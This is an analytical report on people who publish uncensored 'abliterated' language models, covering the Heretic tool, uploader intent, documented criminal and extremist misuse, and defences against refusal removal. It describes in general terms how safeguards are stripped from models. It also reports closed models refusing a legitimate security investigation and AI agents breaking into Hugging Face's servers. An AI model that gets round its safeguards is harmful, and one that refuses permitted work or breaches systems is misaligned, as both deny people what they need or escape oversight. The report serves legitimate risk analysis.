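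New base models could also explain part of the rise, since the earlier waves of uploads in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* appeared to follow major releases. More recent growth in derived models seems steadier. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quotes a Hugging Face report that people added between 180 and 210 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen every day during the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face takes this to mean that individual launches are not the only cause of adoption. But these figures start in January, two months after uncensored models jumped, and cover all derived models, of which uncensored ones are a small part.

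Demand was also rising before Heretic. 10a Labs counted about 30 new GitHub projects using uncensored models each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, some months before Heretic existed, and the firm links it to Ollama and its catalogue. Producers who saw more people using their models had more reason to make them, whatever tool they used.

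Some of the remaining growth may come from models being easier to find. Producers often put "Heretic" in a model's name, as DavidAU does, and a keyword search finds such a model more easily than a fine-tuned one with an uninformative name.

### Newcomers and repeat users

10a Labs writes that Heretic expanded the number of producers from about 640 to over 1,055, but its other figures don't support attributing the whole increase to Heretic. Heretic users made an average of 4.6 models each, so the 820 or so Heretic originals would come from about 180 accounts. Even if all of those accounts were new producers, they would make up fewer than half of the 415 newcomers. Unlabelled Heretic models could narrow the gap, but even if every original since November 2025 had been made with Heretic, the same average would give only about 330 accounts.

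Unless these estimates are off, more than 200 people started publishing uncensored models in those months without using Heretic, or at least without mentioning it. The average may include models that Heretic users made by other methods, in which case there could be more than 180 Heretic users. Some of the newcomers may also be redistributors whom GPT-5 mistook for producers.

People who used Heretic were more likely than fine-tuners to publish a second model. 10a Labs reports that 48.7% of Heretic users published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. The true difference is probably larger, because Heretic users had had at most four and a half months to publish a second model, while some fine-tuners had had more than two years. Producers who worked with TransformerLens, a code library for studying the inner workings of models, made an average of 3.5 models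 each, and those who used refusal-filtered fine-tuning made 2.1.

The number of models per uploader varies widely. If 48.7% of Heretic users made one model each, the others must have averaged about eight to bring the overall average up to 4.6. Fine-tuners who made more than one averaged about five. A few very active accounts raise the Heretic average slightly. Without MuXodious and its 72 model families, it would fall from 4.6 to about 4.2.

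10a Labs rightly concludes that Heretic enlarged the pool of repeat producers, but repeat uploads are weaker evidence of skill for Heretic users than for fine-tuners. A fine-tuner has to collect examples, pay for computing and find out why the result is worse than expected. Someone who gives up after one fine-tuned model may have learned more than a Heretic user who publishes eight, since the eighth Heretic run takes about as much knowledge as the first.

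Few Hugging Face users publish uncensored models, even though making them has become easy. The site had 13 million users in 2025, and the 1,055 producers are less than a hundredth of one percent of them. Difficulty is now a weak explanation for this, though it was a plausible one before Heretic. Tens of thousands of people have starred the program on GitHub, but only a few hundred accounts have published anything made with it. Most people who can remove refusals either don't want to or keep the result to themselves.

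### Identical weights under different accounts

If two accounts publish the same weights, at least one of them could have copied the model instead of modifying it. In *Gemma 4 E4B*, DreamFast compared 23 modified copies of one Google model and found one pair with identical weights and another with almost identical weights. In the identical pair, one account credited the other. In the almost identical pair, neither account mentioned the other.

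An uncredited copy isn't proof of dishonesty. Two people who run the same program with the same settings on the same model may get identical or nearly identical weights. One person may own both accounts, or a friend may have uploaded a backup. Hugging Face also does little to make uploaders give credit. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models to their sources, describes the hub's field for naming a parent model as optional, unverified and often empty. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to fill in the missing entries by hand. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake a tracing tool can make, worse than missing a real copy.

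10a Labs counts repositories, not distinct sets of weights, so a re-upload can enter its data as a second original. Two of DreamFast's 23 models were duplicates, or about 9%. At that rate, about 300 of the 3,471 originals would be copies. The real number is probably lower, because DreamFast chose popular and recent models, which people have more reason to copy.

Somebody could check this without reading much data. *modelDNA* proposes a "fingerprint" that requires reading only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights. If all 3,471 originals were that size, checking them would require reading about a terabyte at most. The fingerprints can also be used to estimate how much each source model contributed to a merge, so they could show how much of a merged model's uncensored behaviour its creator had borrowed.

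### Loss of ability

Removing refusals is harder when everything else must stay intact. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, abliteration is not a "clean excision". Altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently. With the largest and most capable models, the outcome is uncertain, and in many cases the model gets worse.

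In principle, the amount of ability a model loses is a better test of its producer's skill than the number of uploads. A careful producer would test an altered model on mathematics and general knowledge and start again if the scores fell, while a careless one would check only that it no longer refuses before publishing it.

It is difficult to tell how much of the loss is the producer's fault. Some of it may come from the method, and some models may be easier to alter than others. Heretic makes the producer's skill even harder to judge because the program itself searches for an edit that does little damage and measures the result. Much of the credit for a good result therefore belongs to Weidmann, and a model card full of measurements isn't evidence that its author knows how to interpret them.

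A fairer test would compare several people's versions of the same model, all made with the same program. The differences would then depend on each person's choices and on how long each could let the program search, so the test still wouldn't separate expertise from computing resources.

### Skilled people and simple tools

People who use an easy tool may still be skilled. The YouTuber PewDiePie built Ajax, an uncensored assistant for home computers, by fine-tuning a Qwen model with nine billion weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he says OpenAI banned him twice while he was making it, once explicitly for using its models' output to train his own. He planned two more days of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards better results, before removing the refusals again, compressing the model and testing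 it. He used Heretic to remove the refusals, and worried that removing too much would cause "brain damage".

For someone like this, removing refusals is one step among many, and writing a new program for it would waste time. Established producers may think the same way. DavidAU was merging models before Heretic existed and now uses it too. An original published before November 2025 is therefore better evidence of skill than anything an account has done since, although its producer may also have followed a guide line by line.

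The hub records only what people choose to publish. A researcher who writes an excellent tool but keeps it private doesn't appear there, and neither does anyone whose attempts failed. In the 10a Labs data, someone who trains a model for weeks and uploads it once counts as a producer with one original, and so does someone who runs Heretic for an evening and uploads the result.

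## What the uploaders' record shows about intent

A person who publishes an uncensored model may want only a model that answers questions, or may want people to come to harm, and the files can look the same either way. Critics and defenders often run together four states of mind that need different evidence:

- **Intent to remove refusals.** The uploader wants a model that declines fewer requests. Publishing an altered model under a name such as "abliterated" is normally enough to show this.
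- **Knowledge of possible misuse.** The uploader realises that some downloaders may use the model to do harm.
- **Indifference to misuse.** The uploader realises this and doesn't care, or doesn't care enough to take a cheap precaution.
- **Intent that harm be done.** The uploader wants fraud, attacks or abuse to follow.

Someone who teaches lock-picking to the public knows that a burglar may enrol. Very few such teachers want burglaries, and whether they are indifferent to them depends on what they do about the risk. The table shows the same distinctions between knowing about misuse, being indifferent to it and wanting it for four kinds of uploader.

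| Uploader | Means to remove refusals | Knows of possible misuse | Indifferent to it | Wants harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repackaging team, such as mradermacher | No, producers did that earlier | Probably | Unclear | No sign |
| Role-play creator, such as Drummer | Partly | Probably | Unclear | No sign |
| Advocate of user control, such as Hartford | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No sign |
| Seller who advertises attack tools | Yes | Yes | Likely, unless the seller checks buyers | Unproven |

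mradermacher's team can hardly be unaware of what it is converting, since many of the names contain "uncensored" or "abliterated". But by the founder's account refusals play no part in the choice of models, and indifference in the blameworthy sense requires someone to have thought about the harm and shrugged. A team that processes thousands of models may never have thought about it.

Drummer accepts some refusals in exchange for better prose, so removing refusals is only part of his aim. The nearest thing to evidence of indifference among role-play creators is the lack of certain rules. For example, the card for Impish_LLAMA_3B has no rule about real people or children. This is weak evidence because a creator can't enforce a rule on a downloaded copy, although writing one takes almost no effort.

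The uploaders' disclaimers are weak evidence of their motives but strong evidence of what they knew. Hartford compared his model to a gun or a knife, so he must have realised that someone might misuse it. He also sought out objections about criminals and extremists, and decided that his own argument outweighed them. A critic may think he weighed them badly, but he wasn't indifferent to the harm in the ordinary sense. Weidmann remarked that criminal use follows from models being tools, so he also knew about misuse and accepted it, which is different from wanting it.

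Intent is hardest to judge for sellers who advertise attack tools. Lin and colleagues describe two companies, WhiteRabbitNeo and OpenVoid AI, that uploaded several series of models tailored for offensive cybersecurity and also ran commercial web applications on such models. The applications' home pages displayed example prompts, including one that asked how to carry out a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic to knock it offline. WhiteRabbitNeo called its product a "cybersecurity co-pilot". A website's owner might ask the same question to test the site, so the advertising could come from a company that serves defenders or from one that serves anybody who pays. How a seller responds on learning that a customer plans a crime would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have studied this.

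The training data that people choose when they fine-tune models is also evidence of their intent. Of the 637 models in the study by Lin and colleagues that came with a list of their training data, the researchers counted 183 trained on data with refusals and similar content removed, and 454 trained on data containing harmful material. Choosing harmful material goes further than removing refusals. However, the researchers count erotic role-play as harmful, and some of these datasets came from role-play forums and character chatbot sites, so many of the 454 may reflect a taste for adult fiction.

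### From lawful reasons to harmless intentions

Nearly all the creators who have explained themselves in public give a lawful reason, such as user control, fiction or security testing. It is tempting to conclude that public creators mean no harm. The conclusion may be right, but it depends on three further premises:

1. The creators mean what they write.
2. Those who explain themselves resemble those who don't.
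3. A person with a lawful reason has no harmful one as well.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may conceal or misstate their models' purpose. Uploaders also have a reason to write carefully, since in October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. If the platform took down every openly malicious model card, the remaining cards would give lawful reasons regardless of what the uploaders intended.

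The platform removes little. Stokel-Walker found that other models advertised for attacks were still available a month later. This makes the scarcity of openly malicious model cards slightly better evidence that few uploaders have criminal aims, because those who wanted to boast of such aims would often have got away with it. It doesn't help identify uploaders who lie about their aims.

The weakest premise is that other creators resemble the few who have explained themselves at length. Those few are a tiny part of more than a thousand producers. A lawful reason also doesn't rule out a harmful one, since a creator might enjoy the technical work, want customers and not mind who they are.

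People with harmful aims also have good reasons not to publish. A fraudster who builds a useful model gains nothing by giving it to rivals, and uploading it attracts attention. Selling it makes more sense. *Dark AI*, a study by the security company BI.ZONE, reports that attackers can get some uncensored models free and others by subscription for $6 to $990 a month. Uploads to the hub are therefore weak evidence about everyone who removes refusals, because the criminals among them may keep their work private. But the same incentives give a reason to expect few criminals among public creators, which supports the narrower claim about that group.

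The exception is a person with a cause who wants a harmful model to spread. Lin and colleagues found a GitHub project called HitlerGPT, whose developer had trained a small model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The model answered almost all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred. The developer may have been a propagandist or someone trying to provoke a reaction. A model that imitates Hitler could also be used to teach history, though probably not well.

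### What people build with the models

Evidence about use comes mostly from programs that run on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on GitHub and classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers projects designed for hacking, fraud or generating malware, as well as those with content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning that people could use them for either good or harmful purposes.

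The 25% describes the people who wrote these programs, who are usually not the uploaders. One GitHub user maintains a hacking assistant and a malware generator, with 201 and 25 stars respectively, and both run on a version of Hartford's Dolphin. 10a Labs explains that the malicious part of such a project is in its prompts, interface and connected tools, and that its developer doesn't alter the model further. Another 16% of the projects process documents, and a producer whose model is used in both kinds of project has done the same thing in each case.

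About 30% of the projects use Dolphin models, mostly because Dolphin is in Ollama's catalogue and a developer can add it with one command. That share is therefore not good evidence that Hartford has a special connection to malicious software. If malicious projects were spread evenly across models, about 125 of the 499 Dolphin projects would be malicious, but that number would reflect Ollama's catalogue more than Hartford's wishes. By stars, huihui-ai ranks first among the producers 10a Labs could identify, with 4,264 across the 109 projects that use its models.

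The 25% is also uncertain as a measure of the programs, because the firm didn't check these labels against human judgment either. The label "explicitly malicious" is broader than it sounds. The firm counted 257 cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators, so even if all of them were in the malicious group, at least 145 of the group's 411 programs would be something else.

Human reviewers reached a very different result. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models, and counted a project as malicious only when both agreed. They found 14 (6%), of which 11 were for adult role-play and three for adult storytelling; none was a hacking tool. Most of the rest were benign programs for people to run on their own computers.

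| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 229 | 1,643 |
| Who judged them | Two security professionals | A language model |
| Classed as malicious | 14 (6%) | 411 (25%) |
| Other category | Mostly benign | Ambiguous |

Some of the gap may reflect a real change, since 10a Labs collected its projects later. It searched GitHub for words describing applications as well as for model names, which may have turned up more attack tools. But the categories matter as much as the dates, because 10a Labs had no category for plainly harmless projects and Lin and colleagues counted adult fiction as a malicious service.

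GitHub is a poor place to look for serious criminals. GitHub told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times). Developers of the 411 projects made them public under that policy. Some were probably showing off, and people running a live fraud would be foolish to post their code publicly.

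### Documented misuse

Websites that charge for access provide stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues checked settings, read user discussions and monitored network traffic to identify 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Thirty-seven offered adult role-play, eight offered adult storytelling and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some offering more than one of these. The ten hacking services are better evidence of crime in the ordinary sense.

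The role-play service Muah.AI shows how serious misuse can reach a producer's model without the producer's help. It had over 14,000 active users, and journalists reported that its data included prompts describing child sexual abuse. The company had rules against such prompts and had begun removing them, but some users got around the rules. Two of its models were copies of Dolphin that another account had quantized and Muah.AI had renamed. Customers who saw only the name "LLMv1" would not have known whose model it was, and Hartford may not have known that Muah.AI was using Dolphin.

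Some downstream businesses also ignore written conditions. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 applications made commercial use of models whose licences forbade it. Many of those licences probably came from the original developers, such as Meta, but people who disregard a licence are unlikely to obey a sentence on a model card.

Ready-made uncensored models circulate on criminal forums. The same researchers searched three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. About 20 advertised applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for services such as WormGPT and recommended models from the hub. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes forum users with backgrounds in malware installing uncensored models, including a version of WizardLM, to avoid moderation, account bans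 and monitoring. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 7,400 underground posts about AI, 22% of which mentioned uncensored models. These sources show interest and some use, but forum posts don't show how many victims there were.

NPR reported two cases in May 2026 and called the evidence anecdotal. In one, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan the destruction of a building. The original account, in the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, identifies the system as a platform called Uncensored AI. The user said that paying for the full version would unlock instructions for making explosives. Researchers could not get step-by-step instructions from the free version. Nobody has established which model the platform ran, so the case may not involve a model uploaded to Hugging Face.

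In the other case, the security company Alice found a cybercrime forum user who wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another user recommended Weidmann's program, Heretic. The exchange doesn't show that the first user took the advice or cheated anyone. If he took it, he made his own uncensored model and needed no uploader.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models in 2026, and every abliterated one failed its safety benchmark. But the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it.

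This seems to conflict with an article for the Combating Terrorism Center by Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism. He counts more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Both findings can be true if most of those cases involved ordinary chatbots, which NPR says people have used to plan mass violence, but Hadley doesn't name the tools. He also warns that court cases lag behind events by months or years, so the lack of cases involving abliterated models is less reassuring than it would be for an older technology.

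Legitimate use is just as hard to count. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people shouldn't equate "abliterated" with "harmful". He said that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, so Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-weight models. This is a good example of a harmful refusal, but Jernite did not say that the Chinese models were abliterated.

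### The consequence for threat models

The uploaders' record fits a division of labour better than the simplest threat model, in which a single attacker removes a model's refusals in order to do harm. A fairly small group of people, most of whom show no sign of wanting harm, remove refusals and publish the results. Malicious users can then download a capability that they didn't have to create.

Lin and colleagues distinguish the developer who uploads a model from the "miscreant" who exploits it. Malicious users don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, though some descriptions suggest they do. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), terrorist groups can strip the safety features from open models, but the organisation's own pilot study used two stripped models that third parties had made and put on mainstream repositories. These models complied with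 89% and 100% of its requests. By late September 2026, the organisation had counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

If producers mostly mean no harm, finding and punishing the malicious ones will leave most of the supply in place. But some of the others may be open to persuasion, unlike criminals. A fine-tuner could keep a model's refusals of requests about child abuse, and a creator of security models could limit who downloads them. Nobody seems to have tested how many would agree.

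The division of labour also changes what technical defences must achieve. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence against abliteration that makes the easiest ways of removing refusals harder. That would hinder a fraudster who has only just heard of Heretic, but if one skilled volunteer defeats the defence and publishes the model, the fraudster can download it. Developers should therefore judge such a defence against the most capable producer likely to take an interest, even if that person is harmless. A weaker defence could still delay abliterated versions, which Tech Against Terrorism says now appear within three days of a popular model's release.

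### Could attackers do it themselves?

Defenders of public uploads reply that determined attackers could remove refusals without help, and Heretic has made that reply stronger.

The argument is strongest for people with skill and patience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. Between these groups are people with bad intentions who won't go to much trouble. The would-be scam caller had to ask strangers how to get past a model's guardrails, which suggests that not everyone who wants to remove safeguards will do the work, even if anyone can. Even forum users with hacking experience, who could presumably strip a model themselves, install ready-made ones. An upload saves them time, and it may determine whether a less skilled person uses such a model at all. Nobody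 has measured how many people are in that position, and easier tools should reduce the number.

Criminals also have substitutes. The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports that underground AI services typically rely on jailbreaks, commercial models behind a new interface, or fine-tuned open-weight models. Google found that one of these services, Xanthorox, claimed to be an independent model but ran on jailbroken commercial ones. ReliaQuest, another security company, concludes from dark-web forums that for most criminals, abusing an existing model is far more realistic than building one. Taking down every uncensored model on the hub would push some criminals towards jailbreaks, which companies that run closed models can at least detect and respond to by closing the accounts.

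An uncensored model may not make up for a criminal's lack of skill, either. BI.ZONE tested the most popular ones and found that none could produce a finished attack tool. The best scripts had sound designs with broken parts, and the worst did not run. Experienced attackers could save time with these scripts, but beginners would be stuck. That finding may not last, since Anthropic got working browser exploits from GLM-5.3 in 12% of attempts. It also applies less to uses such as writing fraudulent letters, which require no code.

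*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Hadley answers that somebody could run an uncensored copy as a paid service, open to anyone with an account, from a country with permissive laws. Whoever ran it could, like Abliteration.ai, turn customers away, so their intentions would matter much more than an uploader's.
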